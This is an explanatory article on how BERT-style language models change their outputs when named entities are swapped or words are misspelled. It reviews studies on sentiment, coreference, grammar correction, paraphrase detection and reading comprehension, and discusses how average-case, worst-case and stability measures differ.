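# How BERT-style language models fail when names are swapped or words are misspelled

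## What is a BERT-style model, and what would it mean for one to read robustly?

BERT is a language model that researchers at Google released in October 2018. It converts a passage into numerical vectors, one for each word or part of a word, rather than writing text as a chatbot does. A small extra layer turns those vectors into an answer, such as whether a film review is favourable or which words of a paragraph answer a question. The term "BERT-style model" covers BERT and its later close relatives, including RoBERTa, SpanBERT and ALBERT. All of them are transformers, a kind of neural network in which the vector for each word depends on the other words in the input.

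BERT-style models did very well on the standard tests of their day, but when researchers swapped one company's name for another's, or mistyped a letter in the middle of a word by hitting a neighbouring key, the models' answers sometimes changed even though the correct answers had not. How often this happens depends a good deal on how researchers test for it, so the testing methods need as much explanation as the models.

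### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the model in two stages. The first, pretraining, needs no human labels, only text: 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words from books. The procedure picks 15% of the word pieces at random, and the model learns to predict them from the context on both sides. Their example is the sentence "my dog is hairy". If the choice falls on "hairy", then 80% of the time a blank marker takes its place, 10% of the time a random word does ("my dog is apple"), and 10% of the time the word stays as it was. The model has to output "hairy" in every case. Since any word might be an impostor, the model has to keep a context-based vector for every position and not just for the blanks. (A second, smaller exercise was to predict whether one passage follows another.)

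Random replacement in this training affects only 1.5% of the pieces and substitutes whole entries from the vocabulary, so the model gets some practice with wrong words but hardly any with misspellings. The training also encourages the model to learn associations between names and their usual contexts, because these help it predict the hidden pieces of names.

Fine-tuning, the second stage, continues the training on labelled examples of one task. One such task is extractive reading comprehension, in which the system answers a question by marking a span of a given passage. The usual dataset is *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Paid crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlighted the answers, producing 107,785 question-answer pairs. One passage about precipitation includes the phrase "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?"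 and the answer is "gravity".

To handle this, Devlin and colleagues fed the question and the passage to BERT as one sequence. Call the final vector for the piece at position i Tᵢ. Fine-tuning adds just two new vectors, S for "start" and E for "end". The probability that the answer starts at position i is

P(start = i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ),

where the sum runs over the pieces of the passage, and the end works the same way with E. A span from i to j scores S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, and the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start becomes the answer. Training then adjusts S, E and all of BERT's own parameters (110 million in the smaller version, 340 million in the larger) to make the correct start and end more probable. On one of Google's specialised chips this takes about half an hour.

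Each Tᵢ depends on the whole sequence, so changing a name in the first line of the passage also shifts the vectors for the last line, if only slightly. The computation does not guarantee that the same span will still score highest. A model that ignores irrelevant changes has learned to do so in training.

### How WordPiece cuts up a word

BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries, some whole words and some fragments, and a method called WordPiece splits each input word into these entries. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes how WordPiece takes the longest beginning of the word that is in the vocabulary, then does the same with what remains until nothing is left. Pieces that continue a word are marked with "##". If at some point nothing matches, the entire word becomes a single "unknown" marker.

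Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, give an example of what a typing slip does here. The word "nature" is in the vocabulary, so it goes through as one piece with one learned vector. Now let a finger land on "e" instead of "r":

1. WordPiece looks for "natuee" and does not find it. It drops letters from the end, past "natue" and "natu", until it reaches "nat", which is in the vocabulary. That is the first piece.
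2. The letters "uee" remain. "##uee" is not in the vocabulary, but "##ue" is. That is the second piece.
3. One letter remains, and "##e" is in the vocabulary.

So BERT receives three vectors, for "nat", "##ue" and "##e", and none of them is the vector for "nature". The rule is greedy, meaning it never goes back to try a different split, even if one would be more sensible.

The scheme works well enough in ordinary use. It splits "communicates" into "communicate" and "##s", roughly as a grammarian would. Names are split the same way, and Song and colleagues give the example of "johanson", which may become "johan" and "##son". A common name may be a single vocabulary entry, while a rarer one is split into pieces.

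### What should stay the same

A named entity is a person, organisation, place or other thing that a text refers to by a proper name. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) gives the example "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", in which "U.N." is an organisation, "Ekeus" is a person and "Baghdad" is a location. Name substitution replaces every mention of one entity with another name of the same type and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

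Misspellings come in two kinds. A keyboard typo is a typing mistake, such as hitting a neighbouring key, missing a letter or swapping two letters. Kumar and colleagues generated typos with a program that replaced a chosen share of the characters with adjacent ones on a qwerty keyboard. A natural misspelling is one that researchers have collected from people's real writing, and it often comes from not knowing how to spell the word ("definately").

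The requirement on the model is easy to write down. Let x be an input, f(x) the model's output, and B(x) a set of altered versions of x that all deserve the same label as x. A robust model satisfies

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x).

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) uses a set of this kind, containing every text made by replacing each word with one from a list of allowed substitutes. Twenty words with five options each give about 95 trillion texts, so in practice a tester samples from B(x) or searches it.

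Deciding what belongs in B(x) is difficult because the same name swap can change the correct answer or leave it unchanged, depending on where it is made. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested models that judge whether two questions are duplicates, such as "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" If Turkey replaces England in both questions, they are still duplicates, so the model's output should not change. If Turkey replaces England in only one, they are no longer duplicates, and the output should change. The paper therefore used both invariance tests, where the prediction should stay the same, and directional expectation tests, where it should shift in a known way.

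Typos can also change the correct label. The letters "d" and "f" are adjacent on a qwerty keyboard, so one slip turns "the plot is dull" into "the plot is full", and a model that changes its verdict is responding reasonably. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) cites work which found that a significant portion of supposedly label-preserving text changes did not preserve the label, or left human raters in disagreement. Any failure rate therefore depends partly on the quality of the test set, so it helps to know whether anyone checked the altered texts by hand.

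The formula also compares the model's answers with each other, not with the correct answers, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would satisfy it perfectly. Invariance is necessary for robust reading but far from sufficient, so researchers report it alongside a measure of correctness.

### Exact match, F1 and stability

For extractive questions there are two usual measures of correctness. Exact match is the share of answers identical to one that a human gave, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision P, the share of the predicted words that are in the correct answer, with recall R, the share of the correct answer's words that the prediction contains:

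F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a question that some people answered "monsoon trough" and others "movement of the monsoon trough". If the first answer is scored against the second, exact match is 0. Precision is 1 because both words are correct, and recall is 0.5 because two of the second answer's four words, "movement" and "of", are missing (articles do not count). F1 is therefore about 0.67. The score for a dataset is the average over its questions. In yes-or-no tasks, the same formula applies to the "yes" cases, with precision as the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct and recall as the share of the true "yes" cases that it found. Work on grammar correction tends to use a variant, F0.5, that gives precision more weight.

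With either measure, a tester must still choose which altered texts to score. An average-case test draws changes at random and reports the mean. A worst-case test tries many changes on each input and keeps the most damaging one. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, distinguishes the two by whether the changes are tailored to the classifier, as they are in the worst case. Kumar and colleagues placed their typos at random and described the result as an average case. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad evaluation suite, scores each model on its worst result over a set of transformations.

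A third measure, stability, is the share of inputs whose prediction stays the same under every substitution tried, whether or not that prediction is correct. In *What's in a Name?* (2020), researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay computed it using fifty random names per input for most of their tasks.

These numbers can be far apart. Suppose a model processes five short texts, first with the original name and then with each of three substitutes.

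| Text | Original name | Name A | Name B | Name C | Worst of A, B, C | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | no |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | no |
| 3 | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | no |
| 4 | wrong | right | right | right | right | no |
| 5 | right | right | right | right | right | yes |
| Score | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 20% |

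Changing the name affects this model's predictions, although the first four scores don't show it. Each substitute name makes the model misclassify a different text that it had classified correctly, while text 4 goes from wrong to right. If each text is scored with its worst name, accuracy halves. Stability is even lower because it also counts the change in text 4, even though that change corrected an error.

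A model's average score can barely change when names are swapped, even though its worst-case score drops sharply. On coreference resolution, which means working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person, the Bombay group's BERT model had an F1 of 76.47 with the original names and a mean of 76.37 with random ones, but only 60.91 with the worst of the fifty replacements.

Part of such a gap comes from the number of names tried. Suppose each random name has a 2% chance of altering the output, independently of the others. The chance that at least one name alters it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, after ten names and 64% after fifty, even though the model is the same. A worst-case figure therefore means little without the number of attempts, and two such figures are comparable only if the attempts were similar in number and kind.

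Average performance matters most to someone running a service for ordinary typists. Worst-case performance is the better test for anyone who expects an adversary, or who wants to know whether the model's answer depends on how the text describes a company or on which company it is.

### Passing the human score

People began asking whether models read robustly around 2019, because scores on ordinary tests had little room left to improve. On the first widely used version of SQuAD, the human F1 was 91.2. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a system first passed it in September 2018, a month before BERT appeared. Devlin and colleagues then reached 93.2 by combining seven BERT models. On SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that have no answer in the passage, BERT scored 83.1 and humans 89.5, but other systems closed that gap by March 2019.

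Models also overtook the human score on GLUE, a set of nine sentence-level tasks. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) put human performance at 87.1 and BERT at 80.5, though BERT was already ahead on three tasks. By early July that year, the best submission scored 88.4, and *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) proposed a harder replacement.

"Human performance" was a modest bar, though. Nangia and Bowman called their estimate conservative. Their crowdworkers had short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, while BERT had 364,000 labelled pairs for the duplicate-question task alone. With only 1,000 training examples, BERT's accuracy on that task was 77.8%, below the workers' 80.4%. The SuperGLUE baselines were not much more demanding. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that for six of the tasks, five workers voted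 on 100 test samples. On SQuAD, the human score came from comparing one person's answer with other people's, so a minor disagreement over where a phrase begins counted as a human error.

Even a fair human baseline would not have shown how well the models handle misspellings or changed names, because all these scores came from clean text with the original names in place. Detecting duplicate questions was one of the three tasks on which BERT had outscored the crowdworkers. But when Ribeiro and colleagues changed the same name in both questions of a pair, BERT and RoBERTa sometimes reversed their predictions about whether the questions were duplicates.

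## What happens when one name is exchanged for another of the same kind?

In that test, BERT reversed its prediction for 11.8% of the question pairs and RoBERTa for 9.4%. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a reversal as a failure only if the predicted probability also moved by more than 0.1. For example, replacing Hillary Clinton with Nicole Perez in both "Why isn't Hillary Clinton in jail?" and "Is Hillary Clinton going to go to jail?" changed the prediction of at least one of the two models.

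BERT and RoBERTa made the opposite mistake, keeping the same answer when a new name should have changed it, about three times as often. When only one question in a pair got a new name, so that, for example, one asked what India thinks of Donald Trump and the other what India thinks of John Green, BERT still labelled 35.1% of the pairs as duplicates, and RoBERTa 30.1%. The models are therefore not simply too sensitive to names, and a fix that only weakened the influence of names would probably make this more common mistake worse.

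### Sentiment and toxicity

Deciding whether a tweet is a complaint should be easier, since the passenger's destination rarely matters. Ribeiro and colleagues took tweets addressed to airlines, changed either a place ("Cuba" to "Canada") or a person's name ("Sharon" to "Erin"), and ran the tweets through BERT and RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on film reviews, and through three commercial services as they stood in November 2019. The table shows how often each system failed.

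| System | Place changed | Person's name changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| RoBERTa | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| Amazon | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| Google | 20.8% | 15.1% |

RoBERTa did at least as well as every paid service on both tests, although it was fine-tuned on film reviews, not tweets. BERT failed more often than Microsoft's service but less often than Amazon's and Google's. These figures may overstate the effect of a single swap, because each text may have had several chances to fail. The released code, *CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), groups each original text with several renamed copies (two in the documentation's example), but it is unclear how many were used for these figures.

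In an earlier experiment at Google, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) deliberately used famous names. Their paper, *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, covers a toxicity classifier, with scores from 0 to 1, and a sentiment classifier, with scores from −1 to +1. They did not identify either as a BERT-style model, so their results are evidence about text classifiers of the time in general. "I hate Justin Timberlake" had a toxicity score of 0.90, and "I hate Rihanna" had 0.69. The order was different for sentiment, where the Rihanna sentence was the most negative of the four they list, at −0.60, and "I hate Katy Perry" was the least negative, at −0.10.

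The main test used 1,000 comments from each of four online sources. Each comment contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she", which was replaced with the names of controversial public figures. A comment's toxicity score differed by 0.10 to 0.12 on average between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring names, and its sentiment score by 0.36 to 0.42. The standard deviations across names were only about a fifth as large as these ranges, because a range depends only on the two most extreme names.

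Whether such a shift matters in practice depends on the cut-off above which a moderation system labels a comment toxic. At each cut-off, Prabhakaran and colleagues took the comments labelled toxic before or after the swap and computed the share whose label changed, averaged over names. This share ranged from 0.10 to 0.40 depending on the cut-off, which they interpreted as roughly 10–40% of toxic labels flipping. That is a lot for an average-case test, but it is a percentage of the comments labelled toxic, not of all comments. Each swap also replaced a pronoun with a famous name, which is a bigger change than replacing one unknown person's name with another's.

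Some swaps of famous names should also change the score. Prabhakaran and colleagues themselves point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different scores. A list of controversial people makes such cases more likely. Tests with obscure names largely avoid this problem.

### Fifty names for every text

The Bombay group behind *What's in a Name?*, Sriram Balasubramanian and colleagues, searched for harmful names instead of just sampling them. For each input they did the following:

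1. They located the names of the chosen type with an automatic tagger and corrected its mistakes by hand.
2. They drew a name at random from a list and put it in place of every mention of one entity.
3. They ran the fine-tuned BERT model on the altered text and scored its output against the correct answer.
4. They repeated this until they had tried fifty names, then kept the version with the lowest score and the version with the highest.

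The lowest-scoring version of each input goes into a worst-case test set, and the highest-scoring version goes into a best-case one. The group did this for three tasks.

The first was paraphrase detection, which means deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. The group called it "natural language inference", a term that usually means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They selected 218 test pairs from the paraphrase data in GLUE, all with an organisation's name in both sentences, and took the substitutes from the Fortune 500 list of large American companies.

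The grammar correction experiment used a model in which BERT predicts an edit at each word of a sentence from an English essay. The test data had 328 sentences with a person's name and 82 with a country. The replacements for people were about 250 full names built from long lists of first names and surnames, excluding every name in the training data. Each replacement matched the gender of the original. The replacements for countries were 58 of the less frequently mentioned ones.

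The third task was coreference resolution, in which the system clusters expressions that refer to the same person or thing. For example, "Chris Hill our ambassador" and a later "he" that refers to him belong in one cluster. The group used 210 documents from OntoNotes, the standard collection for this task, and made substitutes as they had for grammar correction. When a document used a person's first name or surname alone, they replaced it with the matching part of the new name, so that the correct clusters stayed the same. They calculated F1 only on the clusters containing the renamed person.

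| Task and type of name | Texts | Original | Worst of 50 | Best of 50 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection, organisations (F1) | 218 | 84.82 | 79.90 | 90.03 | 86.8% |
| Grammar correction, people (F0.5) | 328 | 50.93 | 36.51 | 58.32 | 75% |
| Grammar correction, countries (F0.5) | 82 | 47.87 | 32.12 | 51.47 | 63.4% |
| Coreference resolution, people (F1) | 210 | 76.47 | 60.91 | 87.85 | 12.86% |

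The best-case results are as informative as the worst-case ones, which are quoted more often. With well-chosen names, the same coreference model gained 11 points without further training. Many of its errors on the original documents therefore came from the particular names in them. The group's proposed remedy uses this by combining predictions for the original document with predictions for copies that contain familiar names.

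BERT's output stayed the same through all fifty substitutions for 27 of the 210 coreference documents, a stability of 12.86%, compared with about 87% of the pairs in paraphrase detection. These percentages are hard to compare because a sentence pair has a single yes-or-no output, while a coreference document may have dozens of expressions to sort, and a change to any one of them makes the document count as unstable. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, and they still show the widest gap between best and worst for coreference, at 27 points against 10 for paraphrase detection.

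BERT was not the only kind of model with this weakness. The preprint of *What's in a Name?* includes a second grammar-correction model, one that writes out the corrected sentence from scratch and does not use BERT. Its F0.5 was 42.3 with the original people's names, 36.7 with the worst and 45.24 with the best. The spread is less than half that of the BERT-based model, though the two differ in so many respects that this says little about BERT itself. (The preprint also tried extractive question answering, where the search did almost no damage.)

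### From Chris Hill to Sam Rusnock

One of the coreference documents is a transcript of a political discussion. One speaker says that "Chris Hill our ambassador was in China a few days ago" and that "he made the point" to the Chinese. Newt Gingrich is mentioned as a critic, and a speaker replies "with all due respect to Speaker Gingrich". BERT correctly put "Chris Hill our ambassador" and "he" in the same cluster.

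When Sam Rusnock's name replaced Hill's, the model put "Sam Rusnock our ambassador", "he" and "Speaker Gingrich" in the same cluster, merging the ambassador with the politician. A person reading the transcript could tell the ambassador from Gingrich without having heard of Hill or Rusnock, because both versions include the words "our ambassador" and "Speaker".

The way the model builds clusters helps explain this. It first picks out expressions that probably refer to something, then links each one to the earlier expression that scores highest as a match. Expressions joined by these links form a cluster. If two candidates have nearly equal scores, a slightly different vector for the name can reverse their order, and one wrong link is enough to merge two people's clusters. A link can also disappear. When "Sydnie Rabaut" replaced "Arianna Huffington" in another transcript, the cluster that had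 joined Huffington's name to "you" and "I" vanished.

The grammar-correction examples are odder, since the countries in a sentence have nothing to do with its verb endings. One essay mentions "countries, such as Greece or Bulgaria, in which the econmoy relies merely on tourism". The model correctly left "relies" alone, but it also left "econmoy" misspelled. When the group replaced Greece with Oman and Bulgaria with Venezuela, the model introduced an error several words away from either country by changing "relies" to "rely".

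In another essay, a student wrote "I am 20 years old, living in Port-Said, Egypt". The model inserted "and" before "living" in the original sentence, but not when the country was changed to China. The swap makes the sentence false, since Port Said is not in China, but it doesn't change the grammar, so a grammar corrector should treat both versions alike.

Paraphrase detection failed even when the names were not obscure. In one sentence of a pair, workers accuse Goldman of age discrimination over a change in its retirement benefits. In the other, Goldman faced a lawsuit when it made the change. BERT correctly labeled the pair "not a paraphrase", but its label was wrong when Goldman was replaced with Novell, the software company.

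### How much does a single swap do?

All these examples come from a search, which finds failures even when they are rare. To measure the effect without a search, the group made ten more copies of each test set with randomly chosen names and kept all of them. For coreference, the mean F1 was 76.37, a tenth of a point below the original. The score for grammar correction with people's names fell from 50.93 to 49.96, and the score for paraphrase detection rose slightly, to 85.53. The scores had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1 point across the random copies, so none of these differences is large.

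Renaming also lowered the score in a separate experiment on the same coreference collection. In *Improving Generalization in Coreference Resolution via Adversarial Training*, Subramanian and Roth (2019) tested a strong system from just before BERT. About 34% of the people and places that mattered for the test clusters also occurred in the training clusters, so they suspected that the system had learned particular names. They gave the people and most of the places in the test set new names that were absent from training, matching gender and kind of place. F1 fell from 72.96 to 71.84. In one case, after Dirk Van Dongen became Vendemiaire Van Korewdit, the system linked "he" to somebody else. One random renaming of nearly everybody lowered the score by only about a point, whereas the worst of fifty names for a single person lowered the BERT model's score by more than fifteen.

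The stability figure gives a rough idea of how often one swap changes a coreference document. Suppose every document has the same probability p of changing with each random name. The chance of surviving fifty names is then (1 − p)⁵⁰, and setting this equal to the observed stability gives

p = 1 − 0.1286^(1/50) ≈ 0.04.

A change rate of 4% per swap would therefore be enough to leave just 12.86% of the documents unchanged after fifty swaps. The same calculation gives per-swap rates of about 0.9% for countries and 0.6% for people in grammar correction, and 0.3% for paraphrase detection.

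These are minimum values for the average rate, because some documents change more easily than others. Suppose 12.4% of the documents never change and the rest change with one name in ten. Almost none of the second group would remain unchanged after fifty names, since 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005, so overall stability would again be 12.86%. Yet the average change rate would be 8.8%, more than twice the first estimate. If the unstable documents changed with every second name, the average would be about 44%, with almost the same stability. Because (1 − p)⁵⁰ is a convex function of p, a collection of documents with different change rates always has a higher average rate than a uniform collection with equal stability.

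The true figure is above 4%, but it is unclear by how much. The Bombay group also reported that renaming changed about two clusters per document on average, and almost 17 in one document. If that average covers all fifty versions of each document, and 17 was the maximum, then at least 2/17 of the swaps, or about 12%, must have changed something. We can't draw that conclusion if the average covers only the most damaging version of each document, and the description is unclear on this point. The group did not publish the share of single swaps that changed the output, which would have answered the question directly.

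Average F1 doesn't show how a swap changes individual predictions, because improvements and new errors cancel out. It does show that unfamiliar names were not a handicap on average. The replacement names for people came from lists that excluded every name in the training data, and the coreference model did as well with them as with the originals.

### The 85% figure

The most widely read summary of this experiment is in *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies of BERT. According to the survey, replacing names in the coreference task "changes 85% of predictions". It does not mention the fifty tries, so readers could easily think that renaming a person once would change BERT's answer 85% of the time.

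The wording comes from the introduction of the Bombay paper, which describes 85% of test sentences as changing "with a single person name change". Each altered version does differ from the original by one person's name, but it took up to fifty such versions to produce the change. The percentage also counts whole documents, not individual predictions or sentences, and the stability reported in the results section implies 87%.

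Rogers and colleagues describe the brittle model as BERT "out-of-the-box", although the Bombay group had used one fine-tuned on 2,802 coreference documents. They infer from its behaviour that BERT does not form a generic idea of named entities, but note that other researchers could identify entity types from BERT's vectors with high accuracy. These results are compatible, because a vector can encode both that Sam Rusnock is a person and much that is specific to the name "Sam Rusnock", which can change the output when the decision is close. The experiment is good evidence that the output depends on more than the entity's type, but it does not show that the vector lacks the type.

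### Looking for the cause

If certain names caused trouble everywhere, the remedy would be to find them and train on them. The Bombay group looked for such names in the grammar-correction task and reported the search in an appendix to the preprint of *What's in a Name?* They began with about 5,000 first names, treating each as equally likely to cause trouble. In each round they drew a batch of names and a batch of sentences, tried the names in the sentences, and updated their estimate of how much more often each name made the output worse than better. Names with higher estimates were more likely to be drawn in later rounds.

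The ten worst names lowered the score by only 1 to 1.5 points, and on a different dataset they lowered it by a negligible 0.1 or 0.2 points. The damage therefore seems to come from particular pairings of name and sentence, and a name that hurts performance on one sentence may be harmless or even helpful in another. This fits the steady averages, but it also makes the problem harder to fix, because there is no short list of bad names to correct.

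The group then tested whether BERT does worse with names that are rare in the fine-tuning data. For paraphrase detection, they found no strong correlation. BERT did better with Goldman, which appears in four training pairs, than with Microsoft, which appears in more than thirty. It did better with Facebook, which does not appear at all, than with either Microsoft or Google. The group suggested that the differences come from pretraining. This is plausible because the fine-tuning set has only 4,077 pairs, while the pretraining text has over three billion words. But they did not count names in the pretraining text, so their result excludes only frequency in the fine-tuning data as an explanation, and frequency in the pretraining text could still matter.

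A name's frequency seems to have a small effect when the test is large enough. *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu, 2023) used multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, such as what a person will want to do after a doctor recommends rest. The researchers filled in the 200 most common and the 200 least common first names from American records. After fine-tuning, however, name frequency had no significant effect on the accuracy of BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2, an early text-generating model.

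Jeoung and colleagues also measured agreement, the probability that two names drawn from the same list lead to the same answer. For example, if 190 of 200 names give answer (c) and the other ten give answer (a), agreement is about 0.90. Agreement was slightly lower for rare names than for common ones, and this difference remained after fine-tuning in all three models. It was around 2% for BERT and 1% for the other two. Like the Bombay group, they found that average accuracy hides changes in individual answers. But because the difference between rare and common names was so small, most of the variation between names must have causes other than rarity.

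WordPiece splits unusual names into several pieces, which could also explain the failures. The Bombay group sorted the names in the grammar-correction task by whether they had one, two, or at least three pieces, and found no significant difference in the scores. They did notice that some names begin with a piece that is also a common preposition. "Tobey" becomes "To" and "##bey", and "Injuin" becomes "In" and "##juin". In one sentence about two boys stopping "Injuin Joe", the model deleted "Injuin" and left "Joe", perhaps because a preposition did not fit there. A few such cases would not noticeably change the average for all two-piece names.

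An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, used a more sensitive test and reached a different conclusion about the number of pieces a name is split into. Common White and male first names in the United States are more likely than others to be single entries in BERT's vocabulary, so the effect of splitting a name is easy to confuse with the effect of its social associations. To separate the two, they collected 686 names and sorted them by ethnicity, gender and number of pieces. They then put each name into the same kind of multiple-choice questions and recorded which words in a wrong answer made a fine-tuned BERT choose it. When the question contained "Nichelle", for instance, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent", or about 3.4%.

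Doing this for 736 words gives each name a profile of errors. A simple procedure that compared profiles could nearly always tell which of two groups a name belonged to, even when the groups differed only in the number of pieces or only in ethnicity. It could not, however, separate one-piece Asian men's names from one-piece Asian women's names. RoBERTa and GPT-2, which split words by another method, showed weaker versions of the same pattern. So the number of pieces does affect BERT's behaviour. But with millions of questions, even a tiny difference is detectable if it is consistent, so near-perfect separation of the groups doesn't measure how many answers change. Two groups of names can also have different profiles of errors and the same overall score, so this result is compatible with the Bombay group's.

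An and Rudinger also have some evidence that the problem starts in pretraining. They fine-tuned BERT on an enlarged training set in which names from all the groups appeared equally often, and the profiles were still easy to tell apart.

The last explanation the Bombay group tested was BERT's pretraining task. BERT learns to fill in single word pieces, so with a three-piece name it often has to predict only one piece from the other two. SpanBERT learns to fill in whole runs of neighbouring pieces, which might give it a better representation of complete names. It was more accurate than BERT on the original texts but hardly more stable. On coreference, its F1 was 76.71 with the original names, 62.37 with the worst and 86.76 with the best, and 34 documents survived all fifty names, compared with 27 for BERT. On paraphrase detection, its stability was 89.9%, compared with 86.8% for BERT. The group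 concluded that SpanBERT was no more robust, and improvements this small give little reason to disagree. In reading comprehension, by contrast, *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) found SpanBERT more robust than BERT and RoBERTa.

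## Can a model still find the answer when the entity in the passage is renamed?

The SpanBERT result for reading comprehension comes from *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, first posted in 2021. Jun Yan and colleagues renamed the answers to thousands of questions and measured how often BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT still found them. The drop in scores depended heavily on the training data. When the new names were real ones from outside the dataset, BERT lost 2.4 points on SQuAD and 23 on a set of trivia questions.

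### Renaming the answer

An extractive model answers by marking a span of the passage, so it does not need to have met the name before. Suppose the question is who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*, and the passage calls it "a book by British writer Jack Higgins". If Higgins has a different name throughout the passage, the new name is still the answer. Yan and colleagues made such changes automatically, in four steps:

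1. A tagger finds the names in the passage, and the program keeps the questions whose answer is a person, an organisation or a place with a government (a country, state or city).
2. The program decides which words of the name it can replace, and what kind of word each one is. "Jack" is a male first name and "Higgins" is a surname. In an organisation's name, it can replace place names, words that are almost always proper nouns, and words too rare to appear in a standard collection of annotated text, such as "Hufflepuff".
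3. For each of these words, it draws a random replacement of the same kind.
4. It puts the replacements into the passage, the question and the correct answer, wherever the old name occurs.

The replacement names came from three sources. The first was the same test set, which preserved the overall mix of names. For example, Higgins might become Morton Winfrey. The second was databases of real names that were mostly new to the model. First names and surnames came from official American statistics, which include rare names such as "Ashvith", and places came from a list of the world's countries, states and cities. The third was random strings such as "Uqlcs", which have the same length and capitalisation as the original but no meaning. These stand in for names from languages that the model has hardly seen.

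Yan and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on each of five datasets, made five renamed versions of each test set, and averaged the scores, whereas the Bombay group reported the worst of fifty. The table gives BERT's exact-match scores.

| Names in the passage | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 64.4 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 73.4 |
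| Same test set | 78.7 | 62.0 | 56.8 | 53.6 | 59.0 |
| Database | 78.8 | 62.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Random strings | 76.9 | 59.0 | 49.5 | 23.6 | 25.4 |

When the names in the answers were replaced with gibberish, BERT still found more than three quarters of the answers after training on SQuAD, but only a quarter after training on TriviaQA. These scores cover only questions whose answers contain a replaceable name, about 25% of the test questions in SQuAD and 56% in TriviaQA. Over all SQuAD questions, replacing names with others from a database would therefore lower the score by only about 0.6 points.

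Exact match also falls when a model finds the right name but marks a word too many or too few. Yan and colleagues therefore divided the errors into wrong boundaries, where the marked span shares at least one word with the correct answer, and wrong entities, where it shares none. On TriviaQA, wrong entities made up 69.0% of BERT's errors with the original names and 77.6% with database names. Multiplying these shares by the error rates shows that wrong entities rose from about 18% of all questions to 38%, while wrong boundaries rose only from 8% to 11%. On SearchQA, wrong boundaries stayed at about 16% of questions, so the whole drop in exact match came from wrong entities.

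### Passages that may lack the evidence

People marked the answers in the SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA passages. SearchQA and TriviaQA rely on distant supervision, in which a program pairs a question with a text that contains the answer's words, on the assumption that the text answers the question.

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* by taking questions from trivia websites, searching the web for each one and keeping the pages that contained the answer. A page can contain the answer without enough evidence for it. In their example, the question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War, and a page describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film but does not mention the campaign. A person checked a sample of the questions and found that the web pages contained enough evidence for 75.4% of them. Dunn, Sagun and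 colleagues (2017) built *SearchQA* in much the same way, using clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and snippets from Google's results.

During fine-tuning, the model has to mark *The Guns of Navarone* as the answer whether or not the passage connects it with the campaign. If it doesn't, the surrounding words are little help, and the model can reduce its error only by using the name itself. It might draw on what it learned about the film in pretraining, or learn that this title tends to be the answer when a question asks for a war film. Either method also works on the test set until somebody changes the name. Yan and colleagues hypothesize that this is why the two distantly supervised datasets had by far the largest drops.

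The scoring does not discourage the habit. Yan and colleagues used versions of the datasets that Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) had converted to a common format in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*. In those versions, a model gets full credit for the right words from anywhere in the passage, even from a sentence unrelated to the question.

With only five datasets, however, the effect of supervision is hard to separate from that of passage length. In the common format, passages average 137 tokens (words and punctuation marks) in SQuAD, 153 in Natural Questions and 232 in HotpotQA, but 749 in SearchQA and 784 in TriviaQA. A longer passage usually contains more names, which gives the model more wrong ones to choose from. Among the three hand-labelled datasets, HotpotQA has both the longest passages and the largest drop. NewsQA, which has hand-marked answers and passages averaging 599 tokens, could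 have helped separate the two explanations, but Yan and colleagues left it out.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence for the hypothesis in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They used T5, which writes out its answer instead of marking a span. They trained copies of it on the same questions but with better or worse passages, then tested them on passages in which a different name had replaced the answer. The less often the training passages had contained the answer, the more often the model gave the old answer instead of the new name. Since the questions were the same each time, the quality of the training passages is the likely cause.

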